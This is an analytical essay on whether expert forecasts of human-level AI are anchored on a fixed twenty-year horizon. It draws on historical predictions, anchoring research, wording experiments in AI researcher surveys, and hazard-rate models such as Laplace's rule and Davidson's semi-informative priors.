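# Are expert AI timeline forecasts anchored on a fixed horizon, and how can it be tested?

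## The claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away

Predictions of when machines will match the human mind are nearly as old as the electronic computer. Alan Turing made one in 1950, several founders of artificial intelligence (AI) made theirs over the next two decades, and researchers have surveyed one another on the question since 1972. People in and around the field have long joked that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Taken seriously, the joke implies that experts who answer "twenty years" start from that number because it feels comfortable for something large that has not happened yet, and then adjust too little, instead of working the figure out from the state of the technology. Psychologists call this anchoring.

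Forecasters do not all predict the same event. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term used in the largest surveys of AI researchers, is stricter, requiring that unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The early predictions are worded more loosely than either definition.

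### The early predictions

Alan Turing's 1950 prediction does not fit the claim that human-level AI is always twenty years away. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI timelines*, a table of dated predictions, he expected that by 2000 computers would answer questions so much like a human that nobody could tell the difference. His forecast horizon, the number of years between the forecast and the date it names, was therefore fifty years. He was also predicting only human-like conversation, which is much narrower than the ability to do all human work.

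The twenty years come from Herbert Simon, the economist and AI pioneer, who wrote that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Timelines Wiki dates the prediction to 1965, citing a book from that year through a later history of AI. Muehlhauser (2016), who tracked down the original texts of many early predictions for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, dates it to 1960 and reprints the surrounding passage. The earlier date is probably right, because Simon's 1965 book, *The Shape of Automation*, seems to reprint a short book he published in 1960, *The New Science of Management Decision*. *Expert Systems and Artificial Intelligence in Decision Support Systems* lists that title as one of the 1965 book's three subjects.

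The five-year difference doesn't affect the horizon, which is twenty years whether the sentence is dated 1960 or 1965. It only moves the predicted year from 1980 to 1985. When a prediction names a calendar year instead, a dating error leaves that year unchanged but makes the calculated horizon wrong.

Simon's meaning is harder to settle. In the same passage he expected people to keep their comparative advantage in work on rough ground, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service, so Muehlhauser doubts that he was predicting anything like HLMI. That does not strictly follow, because an economist can believe that machines will be able to do every job and still expect people to specialise in the jobs where the machines' advantage is smallest. But the sentence is still weaker evidence of a bold forecast than it looks when quoted alone.

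Another popular quotation is less reliable. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, as saying that a machine with average human intelligence would exist in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and Muehlhauser found enough plain errors in the article, such as calling Turing "Ronald", to distrust the rest.

I. J. Good, a mathematician and cryptologist whose guesses Muehlhauser collected, comes closest to the forecaster in the joke. In 1959 he predicted "a really useful artificial brain" in twenty years, within a factor of 1.5 (roughly 13 to 30 years). In 1962 he guessed that machines would bring about an explosive development in science in 1978, sixteen years later. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine" around 1994, twenty-four years later, give or take ten years. The three horizons average twenty years, but they differ by up to eight,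 and Good described the target differently each time.

A survey from the same era points the other way, since most of the computer scientists who responded expected human-level AI to take more than twenty years. In 1972 the British AI researcher Donald Michie questioned 67 British and American computer scientists. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected machines with adult human intelligence within twenty years, 32% chose twenty to fifty years and 42% chose more than fifty. *Michie and overoptimism* (Grace, 2015) puts the median answer at fifty years, a longer horizon than in almost every survey since. Michie offered only about five options, so some of those who chose fifty might have preferred thirty-five. Even so, the survey has 63 respondents by Grace's count, while the best-known collection of predictions has only eleven others from before 1980, all of them public statements, which tend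 to be optimistic.

### The claim in 2026

The claim is still made despite this evidence. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, describe a "persistent 15-to-25-year horizon bias", in which experts place AGI about two decades away whenever they are asked. They also discuss a large 2023 survey of AI researchers that put HLMI at 2047, thirteen years earlier than the 2022 survey did. Because 2047 is still about two decades away, they leave open whether real progress has broken the pattern or only shifted it.

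The review's wording is stronger than its evidence. It attributes the pattern to early expert surveys, but the 15-to-25-year figure matches what Armstrong and Sotala found in a database of 95 dated predictions, where that range was the most common answer. The most common answer may still be a minority of predictions, and it may not be the most common in every decade. The review also treats the 2023 answers as a continuation of this bias, but by its own numbers the 2022 answers didn't show it. The 2023 median of 2047 is a horizon of 24 years, just inside the range. The 2022 median was thirteen years later, in 2060, which is a horizon of 38 years and well outside the range.

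Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and Sarma and colleagues say that they had to correct overstated confidence in source claims, among other faults. They may have missed one such overstatement in the sentence about horizon bias, which is in a historical appendix. Elsewhere in the review, they rate the movement of forecasts toward earlier dates as one of the more robust signals available. Whether that rating is justified depends on the question that the appendix leaves open.

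### Horizons, dates and slopes

Four terms recur from here on. Simon's sentence, dated 1960, supplies the example.

| Term | Meaning | Simon's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast date (t) | The year in which the forecaster makes the forecast | 1960 |
| Predicted date (Y) | The calendar year in which the forecaster expects the event | 1980 |
| Horizon (H) | The years between the two: H = Y − t | 20 |
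| Median forecast | The year by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened | Unknown; he gave no probability |

The last row causes most of the trouble with old predictions. Simon's "within twenty years" could refer to the year by which he thought the event as likely as not or the year by which he was nearly certain of it, and these could be decades apart. Good was more careful in 1965, when he called an ultraintelligent machine "more probable than not" within the twentieth century. That puts his median forecast no later than 2000 but does not give an exact year. John McCarthy, another founder of the field, told a reporter in 1977 that the necessary breakthroughs would take "five to 500 years", which gives no usable horizon unless we know how he spread his probability across that range. Michie's survey did not ask respondents how confident they were, so the fifty-year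 median from 1972 is the middle respondent's choice, not a year to which anyone gave a 50% chance.

If an interviewer asked the same forecaster in 2000, 2010 and 2020 when human-level AI would arrive, the answers could follow one of two simple patterns. A forecaster with a fixed date would name the same year every time, so the horizon would shrink, while one with a fixed horizon would give the same number of years every time, so the predicted date would move later.

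| Asked in | Fixed date: Y | Fixed date: H | Fixed horizon: Y | Fixed horizon: H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 2040 | 40 years | 2020 | 20 years |
| 2010 | 2040 | 30 years | 2030 | 20 years |
| 2020 | 2040 | 20 years | 2040 | 20 years |

In 2020 both forecasters say that human-level AI is twenty years away, so we can't tell from that year's answers which of them has always said so. For the same reason, a single survey with a median about twenty years ahead is no evidence of a fixed horizon. Testing for one requires forecasts made at different dates.

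A regression can compare many such forecasts. Each forecast is a point on a graph, with the forecast date on the horizontal axis and the predicted date on the vertical axis, and the regression finds the straight line closest to the points (usually the one with the smallest total of squared vertical distances). The slope is the average number of years the predicted date moves for each one-year move in the forecast date. In the table, the fixed horizon has a slope of 1, because the predicted date moves twenty years while the calendar moves twenty, and the fixed date has a slope of 0. A forecaster who answered 2030, 2035 and 2040 would have a slope of 0.5, and their horizon would shrink by half a year each year. The slope is negative when expectations move earlier, as they did between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

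Good's forecasts illustrate how the slope works and how unreliable it is when forecasts are few. In 1959 he predicted 1979, in 1962 he predicted 1978, and in 1970 he predicted 1994. The best-fitting line has a slope of about 1.5, meaning that the predicted date moved about a year and a half later for every year that passed. Without the 1970 forecast, however, the slope is about −0.3, and without the 1959 forecast it is 2. Three forecasts about three differently described machines cannot settle whether Good had a fixed horizon.

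The joke is accurate only if the slope is near 1 and the typical horizon is near twenty years. A slope of 1 is not enough by itself, because the slope measures how the predicted date moves, not how far away it is. Experts who always said "fifty years" would produce the same slope as experts who always said "twenty".

### Why it matters

If a forecaster would have said "twenty years" regardless of progress in AI research, the forecast carries almost no information about AI. A forecast that responds to the evidence can carry some information, though it may still be wrong because the evidence can mislead. Most forecasts will fall somewhere between these extremes, and they deserve less weight the more strongly they are pulled toward the conventional number.

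Organisations already plan around such dates. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind say they are highly uncertain about timing but find it plausible that developers will build powerful AI by 2030. They therefore concentrate on safety measures that a developer could add quickly to current training methods. Other approaches might offer firmer theoretical guarantees but might not be ready in time. A planner who confidently expected twenty more years would have much less reason to pass over those approaches.

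Even if experts anchor on twenty years, that would not show that AI is further off than they think, which is what people often tell the joke to suggest. Anchoring would shorten the forecast of an expert whose evidence supports fifty years and lengthen the forecast of one whose evidence supports five. Proof that experts anchor would be a reason to give their dates less weight, but it would not show whether the dates should be earlier or later.

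### Three separate questions

The joke runs together three questions that need different kinds of evidence:

1. Is the horizon constant?
2. If it is constant, is that a mistake?
3. If it is a mistake, is anchoring the cause?

Enough dated forecasts of the same event can show whether the horizon stays constant, but they cannot show that a constant horizon is an error. Some events are as likely to happen in one year as in the next and give no warning, so a sensible forecaster would say every year that such an event is the same number of years away. Finding out whether human-level AI is such an event requires studying AI research rather than the trend in forecasts.

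Even an unreasonable constant horizon may not come from anchoring. Muehlhauser quotes Patrick Winston of MIT, who recalled in *Fortune* in 1982 that researchers had found themselves "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when money for AI was scarce. Researchers who want a grant have reason to promise results soon enough to interest the funder but late enough that they won't soon be held to the promise, and the same is true each time they apply. Their published horizon could then stay the same for decades while their private estimates were quite different. A regression on published dates would give the same slope for these researchers as for anchored ones. Telling them apart requires other evidence, such as experiments in which psychologists show people an arbitrary number and see whether their estimates move toward it.

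## What anchoring is, and what only resembles it

In the classic experiment of this kind, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each question, they first spun a wheel of fortune in front of the participants to produce a number between 0 and 100. Participants said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then moved up or down from it to reach an estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% for the group that started from 10 and 45% for the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

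Tversky and Kahneman used the word anchoring for adjusting too little from any starting value, even a useful one. The joke about AI forecasts depends on a narrower sense, in which the starting number carries little or no information about the question. An expert who starts from a well-founded number and stays close to it has not made a mistake.

No experimenter gives AI researchers a starting number, so a conventional "twenty years" would have to come from their own memories. People can anchor on numbers they supply themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 8. The median answer was 512 when the sequence started with 1 and 2,250 when it started with 8. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups had probably multiplied the first few numbers and guessed upward from the result. In *Need for Cognition, Cognitive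 Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, Röseler, Bögler and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which people estimating an animal's gestation period first think of nine months. "Twenty years" could work the same way if it were the first number that came to mind.

### How well the effect has held up

Anchoring has replicated better than many findings in psychology. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated 13 experiments with 6,344 participants in 36 samples. Ten effects replicated consistently, including the anchoring effect reported in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (Jacowitz and Kahneman, 1995).

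*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis, found a large effect that stayed large after correction for publication bias (the tendency of journals to publish positive results). Its preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, draws on 2,603 measured effects and puts the difference between high and low anchors at 0.82 standard deviations. But the effect was weaker, or absent, when the anchor was a random number or when participants had an incentive to be accurate. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people will pay or accept for goods, finds a moderate effect, smaller than early studies reported.

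For AI forecasts, some of these exceptions suggest stronger anchoring and others weaker. "Twenty years" is a plausible answer to the question, not a random number, so it may influence forecasters more than the wheel influenced its subjects. A forecaster with a reputation to protect has some incentive to be accurate, which may weaken the effect. It is unclear whether expertise also weakens it. The preprint lists knowledge among the factors that weaken anchoring, but the published abstract does not. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier studies in which anchors shifted judges' decisions and experts' estimates of house prices.

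Psychologists are less sure why anchoring happens. If people adjust away from the anchor step by step and stop too early, giving them less time should leave their estimates closer to it. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues tested this in four preregistered studies. In one, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing hints of about half or twice the true length. Their estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, but a two-minute limit did not make the hints more influential. This was a weak test of time pressure, because people with the limit did not report feeling more hurried, although they answered about twice as fast. The other three studies found no effect of time either. In two of them, which replaced the usual typed estimate with a visual scale or a forced choice, the anchoring effect became inconsistent or disappeared.

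It is therefore safer to define anchoring by its result, an estimate too close to an uninformative number, than by a particular mental process.

### A model of the pull

A weighted average describes that result:

H = wK + (1 − w)H*

H is the horizon the forecaster states, and H* is the horizon their evidence supports. K is the anchor, the number of years toward which forecasts are pulled. The anchor weight, w, runs from 0 (no pull) to 1 (complete pull).

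A researcher whose evidence supports fifty years but who is pulled halfway toward twenty (K = 20, H* = 50, w = 0.5) would state a horizon of 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 35 years. A colleague with the same anchor and weight, whose evidence supports five years, would say 12.5. Their answers differ by 22.5 years, half the 45-year difference in what their evidence supports. Partial anchoring on twenty therefore moves forecasts closer to twenty and to each other without making anyone answer exactly "twenty".

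We can measure w in the wheel of fortune experiment because the experimenters varied the anchor while the groups' knowledge was, presumably, about the same. The two starting numbers were 55 points apart and the median estimates 20 points apart, so w was about 20/55, or 0.36. The same equation implies that participants would have answered about 34% without the anchor's pull.

The calculation is impossible with a single anchor and unknown evidence. For example, the horizon for HLMI in the 2023 survey was 24 years. If K is 20, forecasters would give that answer with no anchoring if their evidence supports 24 years, with a w of 0.5 if it supports 28 years, or with a w of 0.9 if it supports 60 years.

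The weight is also better treated as a group average than as a personality trait. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates and found that they could not reliably measure how susceptible each person was. Sorting AI experts into "anchored" and "unanchored" individuals would probably fail for the same reason.

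### Five patterns that resemble anchoring

**Rounding.** People tend to give horizons in multiples of five or ten. Suppose a forecaster expects HLMI in 2040 and rounds every horizon to the nearest ten years. The true horizon is 24 years in 2016 and 16 in 2024, so the forecaster says "twenty" both times, just as someone with a fixed horizon of twenty years would. Their answers differ in 2026, when the forecaster with a fixed date says "ten". Rounding and anchoring also give different answers when a person's evidence supports fifty years, since someone who only rounds will say fifty, while the anchored researcher above says 35.

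Rounding is easy to find in the survey data. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports the 15th, 50th and 85th percentile answers to six questions that asked for a number of years, and sixteen of these eighteen figures are multiples of five. A cluster of answers at twenty years is therefore weak evidence of anchoring unless it is larger than rounding would produce. Testing this requires comparing it with the clusters at ten, thirty and fifty years.

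**Copying other forecasters** can look like anchoring. A researcher who has not thought much about timelines may repeat a respected colleague's figure. If the colleague changes "twenty years" to "eight years", people who copy will move to eight, while people anchored on the conventional number will stay near twenty. Copying can be sensible when the colleague knows more, but fifty researchers who repeat one person's forecast add nothing to that person's evidence, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks.

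**Choosing a convenient date.** A forecaster may pick a date near enough to matter but too far off to check, as researchers competing for grants may do. Armstrong and Sotala attributed the cluster of forecasts 15 to 25 years ahead in their database to this incentive to avoid being checked. This is not anchoring in the psychological sense, since Tversky and Kahneman distinguished the biases they studied from wishful thinking and from judgments distorted by rewards and penalties. A researcher choosing a convenient date might say "twenty years" on stage and "forty" in an anonymous questionnaire, whereas an anchored researcher would give much the same answer in both places.

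Confidential surveys should weaken this incentive. The 2016 survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) was confidential, and its combined forecast put HLMI 45 years away, well beyond the range in the database. That fits the incentive explanation but doesn't establish it, because the respondents and the definition of AI also differed.

Some forecasters **rely on a base rate**, starting from how long comparable achievements have taken. Suppose two researchers both start from twenty years, one because she believes similar problems took that long on average and the other because the number is familiar. Evidence that similar problems actually took fifty years would give only the first a reason to revise her starting point. In the equation, an informative base rate belongs in H*, because it is part of the evidence. If an analyst mistakenly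 entered it as K, the weighted average would fit the first researcher's answers just as well, so a good fit does not prove anchoring.

**Changing the definition of AI.** Forecasters can keep saying "twenty years" because what they are forecasting has become harder. An earlier survey defined HLMI as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues used a stricter definition, and pointed out that the looser one should produce earlier dates. The target can also become easier. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, asked a new sample in 2019 about machines that could do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median paid worker. The horizon was 41 years, against 42 in the 2016 data when they analysed both surveys the same way. If respondents took the definitions seriously,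 the similar horizons may mean that forecasters had become more pessimistic about any given level of AI. A clean comparison requires the same wording in both surveys.

### Experiments on the wording of AI surveys

Surveys of AI researchers contain their own randomised experiments, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the main one. In the fixed-probabilities version, half the people who received the HLMI question had to say in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of HLMI. In the fixed-years version, the other half had to give the chance of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with settled beliefs should describe the same forecast either way.

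Questions that fix the probabilities produce much shorter horizons than questions that fix the years. The regression by Grace, Salvatier and colleagues implies that horizons were about 29% shorter in the 2016 survey, and Zhang and colleagues found them 57% shorter in 2019. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the combined forecast in 2023 reached a 50% chance of HLMI in 17 years with fixed probabilities and 34 years with fixed years.

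The same survey gave other respondents a question about the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Adamczewski gives the median raw answers for both targets:

| Question in the 2023 survey | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
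| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | Not asked |
| Chance within 50 years | Not asked | 10% |

Question wording affected the HLMI forecasts, including the median of exactly twenty years that looks like a fixed horizon. Respondents gave that median when asked how long it would take for HLMI to have an even chance of arriving. Those asked for the probability that it would arrive within twenty years gave a median of 30%, although a consistent answer would have been about 50%. Respondents were randomly assigned to the two versions, so the gap comes from the question rather than from a difference between optimists and pessimists.

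Tversky and Kahneman had found a similar inconsistency. They asked one group for values that the true quantity had a 10% chance of falling below, and for values it had a 10% chance of exceeding. A second group saw the first group's median values and judged the odds that the true quantity lay above or below them. Consistent answers would have been 9 to 1, but the median answer was 3 to 1. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that the second group had anchored on even odds or on the value in the question.

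A pull toward 50% does not explain the AI results well. When respondents were given fixed probabilities, the median chance of HLMI reached 10% after five years and 50% after twenty, so at ten years it should lie somewhere between. A pull toward 50% would raise that figure, yet the median respondent given fixed years said only 10%. At twenty years the pull should have changed nothing, but the median answer fell to 30%. Only the forty-year answer is closer to 50% than the fixed-probability answers imply, as a pull toward 50% would predict. People given fixed probabilities may instead start from their own short answer for a 10% chance and not move far enough up for the 50% answer. That would be anchoring on their own previous answer rather than on a conventional twenty years.

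It is also unclear which version is better. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, the first group was overconfident, since events it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was underconfident, since events it gave an average chance of 34% happened 26% of the time. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues found no clear guidance on which version gives more accurate forecasts, so they averaged the two.

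The choice of target matters even more. The combined 2023 forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116, or 24 and 93 years ahead. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, which exceeded sixty years in all three surveys they compare. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering about all labour, respondents had considered four particular jobs and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about the hardest job to automate could easily lengthen a forecast for automating all of them.

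### How the headline date is made

These combined dates come from averaging fitted curves, so they are not the answers of a typical respondent. The surveyors fit a gamma distribution, a smooth curve that shows how the chance of HLMI rises over time, to each person's three pairs of years and probabilities. The curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually cannot pass through all three answers. The surveyors then average the heights of the curves in each year and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

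Adamczewski found that this misfit hardly changes the combined forecast. How analysts combine the curves matters more. If three respondents gave chances of 5%, 10% and 90% for a certain year, the mean would be 35% and the median 10%. He prefers the median but has very little confidence that it is an improvement. He puts the 50% date at 2073, fifty years after the survey, when he uses the median and gives the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight. The familiar horizon of about two decades therefore depends partly on which question people quote. He found seven academic articles that reported either result, and six of them gave only the HLMI date.

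The processing also hides any cluster of answers at 20 years, so a test for anchoring has to use the raw responses. Under fixed probabilities, the median respondent typed "20", but the combined forecast was 17 years.

### Why this is not evidence of a pull toward twenty

The wording experiments show that AI researchers form their forecasts at least partly in response to the question. Switching between two equivalent questions can halve or double the horizon they give, so a change between surveys is little evidence that their views changed unless the mix of questions stayed the same.

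But forecasts can be sensitive to wording without being pulled toward a particular number. The fixed-years question mentioned twenty years, and if that number had drawn forecasts toward it, that version should have produced the horizon closer to twenty. It produced 34 years, while the version that mentioned no years produced 17. This comparison still can't rule out anchoring, because the two versions differ in much more than the number. In the question about labour, the forecast for full automation was 93 years, so not everyone was completely anchored on twenty.

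These surveys don't randomly vary the anchor, as the wheel of fortune did. Everyone who answered the fixed-years question about HLMI in 2023 saw the same three periods, so there is no second anchor to compare. A direct test would ask a random half of respondents whether HLMI is more or less than ten years away, and the other half whether it is more or less than sixty. It would then ask everyone for a median forecast. If the two groups answered 25 and 45 years, w would be 20/50, or 0.4, and the implied forecast without a supplied number would be 35 years.

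Even that experiment would measure only the effect of the numbers on the questionnaire. If researchers already had "twenty years" in mind before they saw it, the 35 would include that influence, and the experiment wouldn't detect it.

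## When a constant horizon is reasonable

The hazard is the chance that the event happens in the coming year, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard stays constant, an unbiased expert should give the same horizon every year. The horizon should grow if the hazard falls and shrink if it rises.

### Four forecasters without bias

Suppose a forecaster knows that human-level AI has a 3.5% chance of arriving in any given year, however long people have already waited. The chance that it has still not arrived after m years is 0.965^m, and the median wait is the value of m that brings this down to one half:

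m = ln(0.5) / ln(0.965) ≈ 19.5 years

The calculation doesn't use the current year, so the answer is 19.5 years in both 2030 and 2040. The predicted date moves one year later every year, which gives a date slope (b) of 1. The forecaster produces the pattern in the joke without making a mistake.

Anyone who defends a twenty-year horizon with a constant hazard this way must also accept a 10% chance that human-level AI arrives within about three years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 64. They must also keep the same hazard estimate however many years pass without it. A forecaster who had assumed a 3.5% chance of arrival each year since 1956, when the Dartmouth workshop launched AI as a field, would have given only a 10% chance of reaching 2020 without human-level AI. When that happened, they should have considered whether the true hazard was lower.

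Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession is a way of learning an unknown hazard. Laplace used it to ask how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, given only that it has risen every day so far. Applied to AI, the rule starts by treating every possible hazard from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n years without success, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(n + 2), and the chance of k more failures in a row is:

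(n + 1)/(n + 2) × (n + 2)/(n + 3) × … × (n + k)/(n + k + 1) = (n + 1)/(n + k + 1)

This equals one half when k = n + 1, so the median wait is about as long as the wait so far. Counting from 1956, the forecaster in 2030 has seen 74 failed years and predicts a median wait of 75 more, which gives 2105. In 2040 the forecaster has seen 84 and predicts 85 more, which gives 2125. The predicted date moves two years later for every year that passes, so b = 2. A forecaster using Laplace's rule would have predicted a median wait of twenty years only in 1975.

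The hazard can also rise. Suppose a forecaster is sure that human-level AI will arrive between 2030 and 2060 and considers every date in that range equally likely. The median is 2045, and it stays there until 2030 because the forecaster ruled out an earlier arrival. After that, each year without human-level AI removes a year from the start of the range and moves the median half a year later, so b = 0.5. If human-level AI hasn't arrived by 2040, the median is 2050.

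When the forecaster knows the schedule, the predicted year stays the same as time passes, so b = 0. For example, if the number of transistors on a chip grows at a steady rate, anyone can calculate the year in which it will pass a given threshold.

| What the forecaster believes | Median in 2030 | Median in 2040 | Date slope (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known hazard of 3.5% a year | 2049.5 | 2059.5 | 1 |
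| Unknown hazard, learned by Laplace's rule from 1956 | 2105 | 2125 | 2 |
| Equal chance for every date from 2030 to 2060 | 2045 | 2050 | 0.5 |
| Known schedule ending in 2045 | 2045 | 2045 | 0 |

All four forecasters update correctly, but only one has a constant horizon. An analyst who estimates b from real forecasts therefore can't assume that b would be 0 for an unbiased expert.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

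Davidson's (2021) report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, developed Laplace's rule into a full forecast. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He then asked what someone should believe about AGI's arrival if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI research and that AGI had not arrived.

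Laplace's rule gives a poor answer because its initial probability of success is too high. It would have given the researchers of 1956 a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and 91% within ten years. The rule also ignores everything except how long something has lasted. Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, compares this to guessing that a month-old building will stand for about another month. We know that buildings usually last for years and that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once.

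Davidson therefore replaced Laplace's fixed starting point with two adjustable numbers. The first-trial probability, 1/N, is the chance of success in the first year of trying. The number of virtual successes, v, controls how slowly the forecaster learns from failure. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is:

1 / (N + n/v)

*Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an explainer by Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, shows how v affects updating. A forecaster who starts with a hazard of 1/100 and sees 100 failures lowers it to 1/200 if v is 1, but only to 1/110 if v is 10. A large v means the forecaster was confident about the hazard before seeing any failures.

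The value of v also determines the date slope. The chance of k more failures is roughly ((A + n)/(A + n + k))^v, where A is a constant that depends on N and v. Setting this to one half gives a median wait of (A + n)(2^(1/v) − 1), so the slope b is about 2^(1/v). With one virtual success (v = 1), b is 2, as under Laplace's rule. With ten, it is about 1.07, and as v grows it approaches 1, the slope for a known constant hazard. Davidson prefers values of v between 0.5 and 1, which imply slopes between 4 and 2. He rejects very large values because a forecaster using them would be just as hopeful about the next year after 10,000 years of failure as at the start.

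Davidson's central estimate of the first-trial probability is 1/300. He based it on how often comparable efforts succeed, including ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build, technologies that transformed work and society, and famous mathematical conjectures. He calls all these arguments fairly weak. With v = 1, this estimate gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036, as of the end of 2020, and a median wait of about 363 years.

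The chances rise when Davidson counts research effort instead of calendar years. If each 1% increase in total researcher-years is a trial, fast growth in the field means more trials per year, and the chance of AGI by 2036 doubles to 8%. Counting growth in the computing power used to develop AI gives 15%. His overall estimate, which also allows for the possibility that AGI is impossible, is 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100. A forecaster who counts trials this way can reasonably shorten the horizon when investment speeds up, even without knowing what the new systems can do.

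None of this supports a permanent twenty-year horizon. With Davidson's preferred inputs, the horizon grows with each failed year and the median date is well beyond 2100. A constant median wait of twenty years requires a chance of about 1/29 each year, but he thinks a first-trial probability above 1/50 would be hard to justify. An expert who says "twenty years" must be relying on evidence about AI itself, which Davidson deliberately left out.

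### Progress is visible along the way

The main objection to treating years as repeated trials is that it ignores progress. One sunrise doesn't help bring about the next, but AI researchers build on earlier work and can see what their systems can and cannot do. A year in which machines learn to write working software therefore shouldn't count as the same kind of failed trial as a year in which nothing improves.

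Davidson accepts that the assumption is unrealistic, but says a forecaster can start counting later, from when success became possible, or use a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. When he tried such models, the chance of success was much lower in the early years, but after 20 to 50 years it was within a factor of two of the simpler model's. He also argues that his results depend mainly on the chosen inputs, so a different family of curves would change them little.

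These replies support the estimated chance of AGI by a given year, but they give much less support for the slope. Davidson's step-by-step models give similar results to the simple one because they assume nobody knows how many steps remain. A forecaster who can see steps being completed should forecast differently.

Suppose AGI needs three breakthroughs, one after another, and each has a constant hazard and takes ten years on average. The median wait for AGI is about 27 years at the start, 17 after one breakthrough and 7 after two. Between breakthroughs the horizon doesn't change, however long the gap lasts, so a constant horizon is reasonable during stagnation. It is hard to defend across decades in which the field kept making the required breakthroughs, unless forecasters also kept discovering that more were needed.

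A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went further and called the method useless, partly because AI research has no clear first trial. Davidson partly answers this by setting the first-trial probability from the chance of success over a longer period, such as twenty years, so it makes no difference whether a trial lasts a month or a year. But this doesn't make a trial in 2020 equivalent to one in 1960.

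A steady trend in transistor counts can be extrapolated to the date it will reach a given number. Progress toward AGI can't be extrapolated this way, because there is no agreed scale on which researchers could say they are 60% of the way there. Most experts therefore know more about the arrival date than the isolated observer but less than the person with a schedule, and their own probabilities are the best guide to how much they know.

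### Comparing a forecast with the forecaster's earlier one

If an expert once gave a full set of probabilities, we can work out what the same expert should say later if they have learned nothing except that AI has not arrived. Let F(s) be the probability they originally gave to arrival by year s. If s comes and nothing has happened, the probability they had placed on earlier dates is gone, and the new median is the year by which half of the remainder falls. In the original forecast, that is the year with a cumulative probability of:

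F(s) + ½ × (1 − F(s))

A forecaster in 2020 might give human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2060. If it has not arrived by 2030, the new median is the year by which the original forecast reached 55%, which is the 10% now ruled out plus half of the remaining 90%. On a straight line between 50% in 2040 and 90% in 2060, that is an eighth of the way along, at 2042.5.

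The predicted date should therefore move 2.5 years later over the decade, to 2042.5. A forecaster with a fixed horizon again says "twenty years" in 2030, which gives 2050. The other 7.5 years must come from bad news or bias. If the news during the decade was good, the median should be earlier than 2042.5, and the unexplained gap is larger.

The straight line is an assumption. If the hazard is constant between 2040 and 2060 instead, the new median is about 2041.3 and the unexplained part is 8.7 years. The choice of assumption has little effect here, but it could matter a lot when the gap is only a year or two.

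The test needs the whole forecast because two people with the same median can deserve opposite verdicts:

| Forecast made in 2020 | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Expected median in 2030 without news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising hazard | 10% | 50% | 90% | 2042.5 |
| Constant hazard | 29% | 50% | 75% | 2050 |

Both forecasters say "twenty years" in 2020. If both say it again in 2030, only the second forecaster's answer follows from their earlier probabilities. The first can't claim to have believed in a constant hazard all along, because a constant hazard with a twenty-year median implies a 29% probability of arrival by 2030, and that isn't the probability they gave.

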